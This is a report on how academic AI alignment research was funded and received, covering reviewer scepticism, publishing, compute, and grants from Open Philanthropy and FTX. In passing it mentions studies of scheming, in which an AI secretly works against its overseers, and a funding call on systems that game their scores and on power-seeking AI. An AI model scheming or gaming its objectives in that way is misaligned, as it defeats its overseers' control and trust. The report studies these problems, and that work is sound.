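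The published analysis warns that Gates didn't ask everyone the same questions and, to avoid frustrating people, tended not to ask about working on alignment if they had rejected the arguments or thought general AI would never happen. The 13 interested researchers were 24% of those with an answer, but 13% of all 97. The true figure for the whole group could lie outside that range, because some of those Gates didn't ask might also have been interested.

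The sorting of answers into categories also calls for caution, because one person did most of it, knowing whose answers they were. Gates helped and made some corrections, but didn't check all of it. The broad result, that opinion was split, should hold despite any sorting errors. The comparisons between small groups are much less reliable, and Gates reports the correlations without correcting for having tested so many.

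### Effective altruism and the online forums

Some academics distrusted the people involved more than the arguments. Much of the early work on alignment appeared on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, and most of the money came from effective altruists. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from late 2025, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

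LessWrong put some people off. The forum carried careful technical discussions alongside posts on transhumanism and some confident claims about how future AIs would reason. Krueger wrote there that such claims led more established researchers to conclude that its users were very confident but knew very little. A stricter offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people only after existing members have come to trust them, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join.

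Insiders have made the same criticisms. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, 8 of the 17 experts thought the field was too insular and 9 thought it relied too much on abstract arguments. Two complained about jargon that can make the community sound like a cult, such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected some of the insularity was deliberate, because members wanted to work only with people who thought like them.

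The complaint about insularity in these interviews is fairly believable, because the interviewees had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own field's faults. But they were not a representative sample. They all already accepted that AI might be an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism.

It is harder to tell whether insularity caused the doubts or followed from them. Transformer describes a community that built its own system for training and funding researchers and publishing their work, partly because universities seemed slow. Researchers whom most academics considered fringe had little reason to seek academic approval. But each year they spent writing mainly for the forums left them with less work that an ordinary reviewer would recognise, which would have made the next grant application harder to write.

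The subject has since become much more respectable. Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have no shortage of students for it. The remaining doubts are more about standards of evidence than about whether to study the problem. Transformer quotes researchers who compare recent studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its overseers, to the ape language research of 50 years ago. They worry that a close-knit group that already expects such behaviour will be too quick to see it. They take the risk seriously and want more rigorous experiments. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, agrees that the field needs more outside scrutiny.

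### Did the doubts sink proposals?

None of this shows that a review panel ever rejected an alignment proposal because it considered the subject illegitimate. Ng and Etzioni were talking to journalists and the public, and Gates asked about arguments, not grants. Transformer says that federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research but gives no source. The small number of government funding calls doesn't show how panels scored the proposals they received.

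A rough calculation shows how the doubts could have mattered. In the Gates interviews, 40 of the 95 people with an answer never called the first argument valid. If a funder picked three reviewers at random from that group, the chance of getting at least one doubter would be:

1 − (55 ÷ 95)³ = about 81%

An applicant in 2022 would probably have faced at least one sceptic, but the chance that all three reviewers were sceptics would be only about 7%. In a competition that funds about a fifth of proposals, one unenthusiastic review can be enough to get a proposal rejected.

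But real panels aren't random samples, and program officers try to find reviewers who know the subject. A reviewer who doubts that machines will resist being shut down might still give a good score to a clever project on learning human preferences, because that work is useful even if the doubt is correct. The doubts would have most hurt proposals whose importance depended on the long-term argument.

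There is better evidence that scepticism affected which calls for proposals funders issued. The federal committee that saw no need to change policy in 2016 reasoned, much as Ng did, that general AI was probably decades away. Without dedicated calls, researchers had to apply to general panels, where a sceptical reviewer could most hurt their chances.

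## What did alignment work cost an academic career?

An academic career in AI depends on decisions by people already established in the field. A professor agrees to supervise a doctorate, reviewers accept or reject papers, a department offers a job, and senior colleagues later vote on tenure. In the 2010s few of these people worked on alignment, so choosing the subject carried some risk at every stage. But machine learning was a crowded and expensive field, and many of the problems alignment researchers ran into affected their colleagues too.

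### Finding a supervisor

Doctoral applicants who wanted to study alignment had very few professors to apply to. As late as spring 2021, only one university group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had a critical mass of people doing technical safety research, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021). Many students who cared about safety ended up in groups that worked on something else.

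Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, had advised prospective students to put the quality of a programme ahead of the freedom to study what they thought important, and he stood by that advice. He estimated that someone trained in a safety group would save six months to a year of reading and clarifying ideas after the doctorate. A student who trained elsewhere and later moved into alignment would therefore lose fairly little time. The larger risk was that the student would never move, because people tend to keep working on what they already know.

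Alignment work could also be lonely. Krueger, the AI professor quoted earlier, found graduate school hard partly because the people around him didn't understand or care about existential risk from AI. He later suggested to several people starting doctorates that they try to attend the same university together.

Money was less often the obstacle at the doctoral stage. Gleave was wary of funding doctorates because government fellowships, universities and supervisors' grants already paid for most good applicants, so those who came to him had disproportionately been turned down by other funders. He made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000 from the fund. Elders had five doctoral offers but was ineligible for most British funding after Brexit. He provisionally planned to study robustness, and Gleave mainly worried that he might drift into work with no bearing on the long-term future.

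Fellowships for students interested in the long-term effects of AI were much harder to get. In 2020 Open Philanthropy chose 10 of more than 380 applicants, or under 3%.

But a student could write an ordinary machine learning thesis and take up alignment afterwards, though probably at a company. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) quote Leike, then at DeepMind, as saying that the company's safety team most lacked people with machine learning doctorates.

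### Could alignment researchers publish?

Postdocs need papers most urgently because they have only a few years to win a permanent job. In AI, papers at leading conferences count most, and alignment researchers disagreed about whether those conferences would accept their work.

In a 2023 discussion under the forum post *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a commenter wrote that a serious AI venue expects a paper to demonstrate that something works or to use theory to explain a known phenomenon. Students and supervisors both need publications, so the commenter expected them to choose problems like stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb. The commenter couldn't imagine how anyone would publish enough on aligning a fully autonomous system with the interests of all humans to fill a dissertation, but called these opinions cynical and admitted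 to having little data. A footnote conceded that a purely theoretical paper on existential risk could get published, though with more difficulty than other papers.

Another complaint was that the need to publish distorts what people work on. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post in favour of bringing the subject into universities, argued that academics concentrate on what they can do with current systems, picking subproblems they can solve quickly and neglecting the core difficulties.

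When Krueger described his first year as a professor in 2022, one researcher replied with the opposite view. People often told this researcher that some area was unpublishable, but in the researcher's experience that was rarely true. The researcher thought an unfamiliar idea needed a clearer explanation and a better justification than a familiar one, and that the extra work improved the idea. *The role of academia in AI Safety* similarly argues that writing papers forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems.

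Krueger thought the forums deserved some of the scepticism. Many arguments on LessWrong relied on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems will behave as rational agents. People argued about what counts as "optimization" without a formal definition or a detailed experiment to refer to, and he doubted that such arguments could ever become very clear. A conference reviewer could reject a paper like that without being prejudiced against alignment.

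Both sides agreed that conference reviewers wanted proofs or experiments, but they disagreed about how many alignment ideas could be put in that form without losing what mattered. One sceptic suspected that anybody who managed to simplify the problem usefully would already have solved the hardest part. The researcher who said alignment work was publishable still thought that computer scientists were too dismissive of speculative and conceptual work, and that machine learning researchers undervalued careful studies of how existing systems fail. Another participant pointed out that the harm done by demanding rigour is hard to see, since nobody can point to the discoveries that a field missed.

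Some of this can be checked against conference records. A rejection alone is weak evidence that a paper's subject was to blame, because these conferences reject most submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that NeurIPS accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions in 2021, or 25.6%. Authors' median estimate of their own chances was about 70%. Someone that optimistic could easily blame the subject for a rejection that had nothing to do with it.

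Some safety topics did very well at conferences. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) grouped conference submissions by topic and compared the groups' acceptance rates. The highest rate, 53.33%, was for papers on attacks against models whose inner workings the attacker can't see, a topic within adversarial robustness. This was about twice the 26.5% that *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) gives for all submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, in 2020. The groups may have been small, since 53.33% could be 8 papers out of 15, so the exact ranking shouldn't carry much weight. Still, such a high rate is hard to reconcile with a general prejudice against safety research.

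By 2024, ICLR had a subject area whose name included safety, fairness and privacy. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of reviews written with the help of chatbots, counts 535 papers in that area.

None of this shows how conceptual alignment papers fared. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It compares acceptance rates across 146 topics at ICLR between 2021 and 2026, including among papers with similar review scores, but it covers only topics with at least 250 papers. The conference count described earlier includes 34 accepted papers on scheming and deception across all three main conferences. At a 25% acceptance rate, that implies about 136 submissions, too few for the topic to be included even if all had gone to ICLR.

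The claim that safety research was unpublishable is wrong, at least for robustness, though the narrower claim about conceptual work could still be right. The complaint that fear of rejection distorted what people researched is even harder to check, because it concerns papers they decided not to write. For example, a student who switched to adversarial attacks because they expected a rejection would appear in the records as a success.

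Even a moderate penalty would have mattered to a postdoc. Suppose a paper goes to three conferences in turn, with the same chance each time:

chance of acceptance somewhere = 1 − (1 − acceptance rate)³

At the NeurIPS acceptance rate of 25.6%, a paper submitted to three conferences has a 59% chance of being accepted by at least one, if the decisions are independent. If working on alignment lowered that rate by a third, the chance would be 43%. Waiting for a third conference can take up much of a short contract. *An Open Review of OpenReview* argues that when conferences reject many good papers, decisions become subjective and biases towards certain topics and institutions become widespread. All authors faced this uncertainty, but a postdoc in a new subject could expect fewer sympathetic reviewers.

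Machine learning postdocs had a good alternative if they failed to become professors. One commenter on Krueger's reasons for choosing academia noted that someone who tried for a post at a top-20 university and didn't get it could become a research scientist at a company, which required much the same preparation.

### Krueger's first years at Cambridge

Krueger is a well-documented example of a new professor who named alignment as a subject. He did his doctorate at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and accepted a tenure-track post at the University of Cambridge in early 2021. He explains in the Future of Life Institute's profile *David Krueger* that he entered AI because he was worried about its effects on society, especially existential risk. He considers technical research potentially important but unlikely to be decisive.

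That belief helps explain why he preferred a university. In *AI x-risk reduction*, he estimated that a professor could train about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone at a company. He also wanted to speak publicly, and thought tenure would protect him. Companies, he argued, didn't support many kinds of outspoken advocacy and were unlikely to back rules that threatened their business. His personal reasons were that he had more ideas than he could pursue alone, didn't much like coding and didn't want a boss.

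Krueger accepted that companies had more resources and imposed fewer duties. He also thought the choice depended on timing, and that academia looked clearly better if advanced AI was more than five to ten years away. Some readers disagreed with his arithmetic on mentoring. One expected the field to grow faster through research that gave other people something to work on, and pointed out that students could get mentoring from ordinary doctoral programmes. Another stressed how hard it was to get a tenure-track post at a top-20 university. Krueger had been willing to move anywhere, and would have reconsidered academia if no university in about the top 100 had wanted him.

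When he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund as a new professor, he was short of student funding and computing hardware. Cambridge had offered him the job after many funding deadlines had passed, so most prospective students couldn't apply for scholarships that year, and international students had limited options anyway. The laboratory he was joining had around two GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computation in training a model) per student, scattered across small servers and workstations. A current student told Gleave that the shortage limited which experiments people could run and wasted their time.

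The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which the same grantmakers run, later said the group had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them state of the art. Gleave's 2021 figure of around two is probably more reliable, because he wrote it when he assessed the application.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Krueger $200,000. In the later description, this was start-up money for computing, but in the original account Krueger could also use it to pay students and could divide it as he liked. Gleave saw a risk that Krueger might hire a student the fund wouldn't have chosen, but thought it mattered more that Krueger could make quick offers to applicants with short deadlines from other universities.

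The Long-Term Future Fund also expected another donor to want to help, and arranged to get back the first $120,000 of any money Krueger received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) then listed $1 million from Jaan Tallinn for Krueger's group. Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 over four years. If the donors paid all of this, the group received between $1.33 million and $1.45 million, depending on whether the repayment had already been deducted from the $1 million.

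After about a year at Cambridge, Krueger said he hadn't been short of funding and didn't expect to be soon. His main complaint was a rule limiting him to eight doctoral students at a time. He had seven by January 2023, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (Trazzi, 2023). One of them, Lauro Langosco, held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Krueger also wondered whether academia was the wrong place to be when so much money was available. He expected to spend about $1 million a year as a professor and thought it worth considering how to spend ten times that.

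His experience shows that an alignment professor could raise a large sum in 2021, but he was unusually well placed. He had already helped write several AI safety research agendas and had published on robustness, and all three donors knew the field. Gleave also said the fund didn't want to support academic groups indiscriminately, because he thought most of the best academic AI research came from the top 20 or so universities. A researcher with the same interests at a less famous university couldn't count on similar help.

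Several fairly senior people in machine learning had come to Krueger with their own worries about existential risk, and he thought the field was close to taking it seriously. But in his view, they still doubted the solutions that safety researchers proposed and didn't understand why the safety community had chosen its particular technical problems. He told Trazzi that safety researchers misunderstood them too.

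David Krueger thought there was a good chance that within about five years AI safety would be mainstream enough to be a good career move for an academic. If Saphra's description of the subject in late 2025 is right, that took about three years. CIFAR's page *David Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor at Montreal, with a research chair from the Canadian government's AI strategy since 2025.

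### Tenure and the letters

A US university deciding on tenure asks senior professors elsewhere to write letters about the candidate's work. Alignment had few senior professors, so many of the letters would have to come from professors in neighbouring fields. A robustness specialist could easily explain why a new defence against adversarial attacks was important, but might struggle to say whether a paper on deceptive AI was a real advance or even addressed a sensible question. In the Gates interviews of 2022, fewer than half of the machine learning researchers had heard of AI alignment. Researchers at non-profits and companies often knew the work better, but a committee might well prefer letters from professors.

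These letters probably had little chance to do harm before 2023. Russell and Dietterich were well established when they won their safety grants in 2015, and most professors who began their careers in alignment started too late to come up for tenure by then. Someone hired in 2021 would normally come up around 2027. Fear of a bad tenure decision could still influence what a junior professor chose to study.

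Krueger advised people who wanted a faculty job to go along with academic incentives to some extent. He didn't think the incentives elsewhere were much better. Companies want to build things whether or not that is wise, and he had heard that personality and fashion had too much influence over which research people admired on the forums. He also came to like posts outside the tenure track. At Cambridge, researchers in these posts can supervise students and run a group without having to teach, but the posts are less secure and less prestigious.

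### Compute, pay and the pull of companies

Companies could offer researchers much more computing power than universities could. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) analyses 650 notable models and counts a model as large-scale if its computing use was in the top quarter among its contemporaries. Teams made up entirely of company researchers trained about 81% of the large-scale models in 2022, and the academic share had fallen sharply. Even an academic project run on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US used less than 1% of the computing that went into the largest company model. The study names limited academic funding as a key reason for the gap.

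*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of language researchers, found that access to GPUs was uneven. Fifteen respondents (6.6%) had 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported, while 87.8% of respondents had 9.7%, an average of five or six each. The total is rough because some colleagues may have counted the same shared machines. Researchers at large companies had more GPUs than academics, and students had the fewest. But researchers at small companies also had few GPUs and seemed to have the least trouble running experiments, so the number of GPUs wasn't the only thing that mattered.

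The table gives a rough estimate of how much computing each grant could buy at $2 per GPU-hour (one chip running for an hour), a price chosen for convenience. The first two rows assume that the grant pays for students at the 2023–24 North Carolina rate and that the rest goes to computing. The average Future of Life Institute project of 2015 supports one student for two years with 15% overhead. The largest NSF foundation grant of 2023 supports two students for three years with 55% overhead, and the professor takes no summer salary. The last row assumes that Krueger spent the whole $200,000 on rented computing.

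| Grant | Left for computing | GPU-hours | Time on 8 GPUs | Time on 3,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, $160,000 | $7,400 | 3,700 | 19 days | 1.2 hours |
| NSF, $800,000 | $148,000 | 74,000 | 13 months | 25 hours |
| Long-Term Future Fund, $200,000 | $200,000 | 100,000 | 17 months | 33 hours |

The last column uses the largest number of GPUs that any respondent to the 2023 survey reported. At $4 an hour, all the times would halve. The chips of 2015 were also much slower, so the table overstates how much computing the first grant could have bought. Eight GPUs for 19 days would allow plenty of small experiments, but a single failed attempt to train a larger model could use up the whole amount.

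Academics can also wait longer for a model to train instead of paying for more hardware. The title of *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of training models on academic hardware, refers to this trade-off. The study surveyed researchers about how many of their university's GPUs they could use and for how long. A professor with years of tenure ahead can wait much more easily than a postdoc whose contract is running out.

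Everyone in academic machine learning was short of computing power, but this became a serious problem for alignment fairly late, because much of the early work was theory and needed no GPUs. By 2021, one commenter was asking Krueger what safety-minded professors of natural language processing should do, since companies had produced almost all the high-impact work in that field for three years. Such professors might want to study debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer, but debate is hard to test without a good language model. The commenter feared that professors would do little useful research themselves and mainly supply graduates to companies. Krueger suggested working with companies or lobbying for government money. He was also more optimistic than most people about learning from small, simplified problems.

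Even an academic with plenty of GPUs might have no access to the most capable models. Krueger expected good open models to appear, and found companies such as Anthropic keen to give academic collaborators access, although he hadn't yet asked them for anything specific. After his first year he had still done less work with large models than he wanted, which he blamed partly on the limits of OpenAI's paid interface. He had also heard that large models were clunky to use even inside a company. Someone who knew DeepMind replied that this was mostly false, because colleagues had already written solutions for the common tasks.

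Academia also paid less than companies did. The Long-Term Future Fund supported a doctoral student at Oxford whose stipend was £15,000 a year, about $21,000. In counting safety spending, Farquhar assumed $300,000 for each company researcher. That figure is a guess at what an employee costs the company, so the difference in take-home pay would have been smaller. Krueger says he basically ignored salary, but another researcher told him that even an altruist should consider it, because someone on a typical company salary can donate much more.

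Money wasn't always the main reason researchers chose industry. Rowan Zellers, who worked on AI in general rather than alignment, had several academic offers in 2022 and turned them all down for OpenAI. He gives two main reasons in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*: the company seemed the best place to do the work he cared about, and he and his partner liked San Francisco.

Alignment researchers had another reason to leave academia. Many expected a company to build the first AI system as capable as a person, and hoped to influence how it did so. Krueger agreed that someone working on the project that built this system would have more influence than a professor outside the project, but thought it was hard to know in advance which project that would be.

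## How did private funders and universities handle grants to academics?

Open Philanthropy gave academics more money for alignment research than any other private funder did, but most academics could not apply until late 2021, when it opened a call for alignment projects. Before then, its staff negotiated directly with a few professors and ran a small yearly competition for doctoral students.

### A centre at Berkeley

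The largest academic recipient was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell leads at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch it in August 2016. According to the foundation's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), its staff knew of no other mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was as focused on the risks that worried them most. They had discussed funding his work several times, and began planning a centre with him after making AI risk a priority for 2016.

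They hoped the centre would make it easier for newcomers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and would let people already in the field spend more time on it. They also wanted a well-funded group at a major university to establish the subject as part of mainstream machine learning. They had the impression that philanthropists who successfully build new fields very often pay for academic centres.

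The planned research included inferring people's goals from text and video, and studying how the limits of human reasoning affect what people value. Russell's collaborators included the psychologist Tom Griffiths and computer scientists from three universities. Reviewers in a general competition might have marked down a proposal that mixed disciplines in this way, if the Australian findings on interdisciplinary proposals also apply to computer science.

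Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of this was already committed or soon would be. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year.

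Russell had also asked NSF for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the answer, which was months away, because it understood that such grants were very hard to win. It knew of no other funder likely to give the centre a substantial sum soon, even though Russell was the author of a leading AI textbook.

The staff put the chance of success at 50%. They defined success as the centre spending at least $2 million a year two years later and having a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers. In January 2021 the foundation renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. That figure dates from an April 2024 update, which may be why the total given earlier was $11 million. The renewal more than doubled yearly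 support to $2.4 million, still about a third of what Russell had thought the centre could eventually use.

### Forty doctoral fellows

From 2018 Open Philanthropy also paid doctoral students directly. It reported that the first class had seven fellows, and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) describes the second. Across its five classes from 2018 to 2022, the programme committed about $8.7 million to 40 students.

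| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Share chosen | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | under 4% | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | under 5% | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | under 3% | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | 1% | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not given | not given | $1,840,000 |

For 2021, Good Ventures gives five fellows and $1.3 million, which hardly changes the odds.

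*Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised a $40,000 yearly stipend plus tuition and fees for up to five years. Students who already had funding could also apply if the community appealed to them. Many applicants may have just wanted a good fellowship, so the number of applicants doesn't measure how many students wanted to work on alignment.

The foundation didn't require applicants to have an alignment project. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research. In the class of 2018, Felix Berkenkamp worked on robots that explore safely, and Aditi Raghunathan worked on machine learning that stays reliable under attack. Few people would call Noam Brown's earlier work safety research, since he had built the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker. The foundation let fellows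 decide which research would be most valuable, and planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

Each fellow came with five years of funding, which covered the main cost of taking on a doctoral student. A professor who was sympathetic to alignment research but had no grant for it could therefore supervise a fellow, though Open Philanthropy chose only a few. Ruth Fong, an Oxford student in the first class of fellows, had a post at Princeton by 2022 and won a grant from the foundation's open call.

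### The 2021 call

Anyone could apply to this call, which offered up to $1 million over two years for work with deep learning systems. Open Philanthropy wanted projects in four areas:

- measuring risks, such as a system that finds a way to score well without doing its task
- giving useful human feedback on work too complicated for a person to check easily
- working out what happens inside a neural network
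- making AI systems truthful and honest

Applicants sent a project description of two to five pages, compared with the 15 pages the Future of Life Institute had wanted in 2015. They had to describe the project's steps and what they hoped to learn, then explain how the result would reduce the risk that power-seeking AI systems would leave people with little or no say in what happens to them. The foundation advised them to spend most of the proposal on the project itself, but said it would examine that explanation critically.

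Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients and a total of $16,604,737 as of May 2025. An earlier version by Open Philanthropy lists 23 recipients and a total of $15,700,072. All of the 24 except Peter Clark worked at universities or other degree-granting institutes. Clark worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which Oren Etzioni ran.

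The average award was about $692,000, more than four times the average project grant in 2015. With 10% overhead, it would pay for nearly ten student-years at the North Carolina rate if the professor bought no computing. But the grants lasted two years, less than half of a doctorate, and the foundation would not renew them, though it said it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for a larger, longer grant.

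The call reached researchers with established reputations in other parts of the field. David Blei of Columbia is best known for statistical methods that sort documents by topic, and Dan Klein of Berkeley for language processing. At least four recipients already had a connection with Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Fong had held its fellowship, David Krueger had received its funding at Cambridge, Michael Wellman was one of Russell's partners in CHAI, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had trained with Russell at Berkeley. There may have been other connections, but the grants did not go only to people in Open Philanthropy's existing circle.

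Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published the number of applicants to its call, so readers can't tell how many good academic proposals went unfunded, as they partly can for the 2015 round.

### The universities' share

The grants described so far, with two other substantial ones, give a rough picture of how concentrated the academic money was.

| Recipients | Awarded | Amount |
|---|---|---|
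| CHAI, three grants | 2016 to 2021 | $17.7 million |
| 24 projects from the open call | 2022 | $16.6 million |
| 40 doctoral fellows | 2018 to 2022 | $8.7 million |
| Alignment research at Stanford | 2021 | $1.5 million |
| Jacob Steinhardt's students at Berkeley | 2019 | $1.1 million |

CHAI's total includes a $200,000 supplement from Open Philanthropy for students and postdocs. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records Steinhardt's grant, which paid for work on robustness and on learning human values. CHAI received 39% of the $45.6 million in the table, and Berkeley as a whole received at least 41%. The table omits some smaller grants, many to other universities, so Berkeley's actual share was somewhat lower. Its share was higher before the 2022 awards.

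Universities did fairly well in 2022, when Open Philanthropy spent roughly $73 million on AI safety. The open call and that year's fellowships came to $18.4 million, about a quarter of the total. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology also received about $13.3 million for research on trends in AI and their effects. That grant was not for alignment, but counting it raises the universities' share to about 43%.

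But 2022 was unusual, because the call committed two years of money at once. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* uses the grants database to show that technical safety funding peaked in 2022 and had fallen to $28 million by 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the 2024 money, and spending on everything else had dropped by about 80% in two years.

Non-profits could also receive money on easier terms. Open Philanthropy's database lists a $9.42 million grant to Redwood Research for general support, which an organisation can spend as it thinks best. The grant was more than six times the size of Stanford's award for alignment research.

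### Did applicants need to know the right people?

Some academics complained that it was much easier to get money from effective altruists if you already knew them. One student had an adviser who wanted to work on AI safety but lacked the money, and the student worried that they were the adviser's only connection to the movement. The student thought the adviser should have found funding easily, because donors elsewhere in the movement were talking at the time about having more money than good projects.

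The worry had some basis. CHAI's first grant came out of private discussions, and very few people made the decisions. Daniel Dewey investigated the fellowship classes of 2018, 2019 and 2021, the class of 2020 with a colleague, and grants connected with CHAI. He had also helped run the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme. A professor who failed to convince him had few other funders to approach. Nick Beckstead helped write the 2021 call and then ran the FTX Future Fund, the only other funder of comparable size.

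However, Bergal's fellowship advertisement appeared on the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, and the 2021 call funded many people from outside the movement. Personal ties probably mattered most for the largest grants and in the years before that call. An open call doesn't remove the advantage of knowing the funder, since someone who knows its staff can find out what they want before applying.

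In 2022, one academic also complained that these funders combined unusual subjects with an unusual way of paying for research, though either alone might have been acceptable. A professor who recommends a new foundation with cryptocurrency money and a plan for humanity's long-term future has to explain a lot about the funder, which isn't necessary with a government programme. The risk was greater for a postdoc, who might leave a recognised academic post for a short private grant on a subject that few hiring committees knew. The academic suggested that funders use the ordinary system where possible, for example by consulting senior professors and sending announcements through department offices.

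Funders wanted to know whom they were paying, partly because they had worried since 2015 about applicants who relabelled their existing work as alignment research. They also risked paying for research that made AI more capable without making it safer. For instance, a better way of training a language model on human feedback may make it more obedient and also help a company sell it. Open Philanthropy accepted some overlap between safety and capability, since it requested proposals for honest systems that still did well on standard benchmarks. But it expected better results from researchers who understood why it was worried. Research plans change, and researchers who share a funder's purpose are more likely to change them in ways the funder would like.

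Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives a similar reason for its policy work, where it found that relatively few people shared its focus on the most transformative kinds of AI.

Asking applicants to explain how their work would reduce the risk of losing control of AI was a sensible way to test their understanding, but it didn't reliably show whether they were sincere. Someone who had read the right essays could write a convincing page and then continue the same research as before. A good interpretability researcher who thought the scenario far-fetched would have to argue from a premise they didn't believe, or not apply. Many of the machine learning researchers Gates interviewed that winter never accepted the basic argument for alignment, so the question may have put off many capable people.

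In 2025 Open Philanthropy opened the next call this broad, planning to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. It was easier to enter because applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Relying on a few donors had a more obvious danger. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the FTX Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million of its cryptocurrency money, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, by the end of 2022. It said its main aim that year was to test new ways of giving. It ran an open call and tried regranting, in which a funder gives chosen people a budget to distribute as they see fit.

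One of its academic grants was $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine's work on alignment theory at Cornell, over twice the average award from Open Philanthropy's call. Theory needs little computing, so nearly all of the money could go to people.

The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. *FTX's 'Effective Altruism' Future Fund Team Resigns* (2022) quotes their open letter, in which they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Researchers who had already received their money could also lose it, because the bankruptcy process could reclaim payments from the three months before the filing. A professor might have hired a postdoc in September with money that creditors could ask for in December.

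When the Future Fund closed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy also paused most of its grantmaking on long-term risks, by its own account. It honoured existing commitments and still considered urgent requests, but held off on evaluating most new applications. By the count of safety grants described earlier, these two funders had supplied about 90% of the money from the four main funds in 2022, so alignment researchers seeking replacement grants that November had lost access to most of their usual funding.

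Open Philanthropy invited applications from people affected by FTX's collapse. They could apply if the Future Fund had never paid them, or if they had received money and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors and depositors. Open Philanthropy warned them not to assume they would get anything.

Open Philanthropy gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years, as part of a grant programme, for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise. That would support between one and two doctoral students a year. Open Philanthropy reported that another $753,162 helped individual grantees move to other careers or jobs.

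Levine also received $342,645 from Open Philanthropy for his work on alignment and safety. *Cornell University AI Safety Research*, the foundation's record of the grant, doesn't connect it with FTX. If it was meant as a replacement, it covered 23% of the original sum. How much Levine lost depends on how much the Future Fund had paid him before it closed, and neither funder's announcement gives that figure.

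### Why a university might not welcome a gift

Even a professor with a willing donor needed the university to accept the money, and low overhead made that harder. Open Philanthropy seems to have dealt with this at Berkeley by choosing a round sum for research and then allowing a tenth of the total grant for overhead. Subtracting a tenth from the $5,555,550 for CHAI leaves $4,999,995, and doing the same for Steinhardt's $1,111,000 leaves $999,900.

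A university with a 55% federal rate would normally charge $2.75 million in overhead on $5 million of direct costs. On this reading, Berkeley received about $556,000, or $2.2 million less. The real gap was smaller because of the exclusions described earlier, but the university still had to cover it from other funds. Administrators may accept this for a famous professor and a new centre, but be less willing to do so for an assistant professor with one small grant. The Future of Life Institute's 15% cap had already caused similar confusion in 2015.

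Universities also hire and buy slowly. They usually have to advertise a post, fit it into a salary scale and follow purchasing rules written to protect public money. These rules suit a five-year project better than a three-month experiment that needs an engineer next week.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an independent non-profit, exists largely to get around such delays. It pays for things on behalf of university groups that work on existential risk. If a professor needs a programmer, BERI can employ one to work with the group. The money never enters the university's accounts, so the university takes no overhead from it.

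CHAI used the service heavily. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $705,000 over two years to support CHAI and to pay machine learning researchers whom BERI had hired. It later added $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time cluster administrator. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* records another $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing. These grants total $2.3 million, compared with the $17.7 million that Open Philanthropy gave to CHAI through the university.

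The arrangement continued after the shortage had eased. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants list includes $775,000 to Berkeley for the InterACT Lab, which studies how robots and other AI systems interact with people, and $59,400 to BERI for the same lab. The university was evidently still the better place for most of the money, because it enrols the students and, unlike BERI, can award them doctorates.

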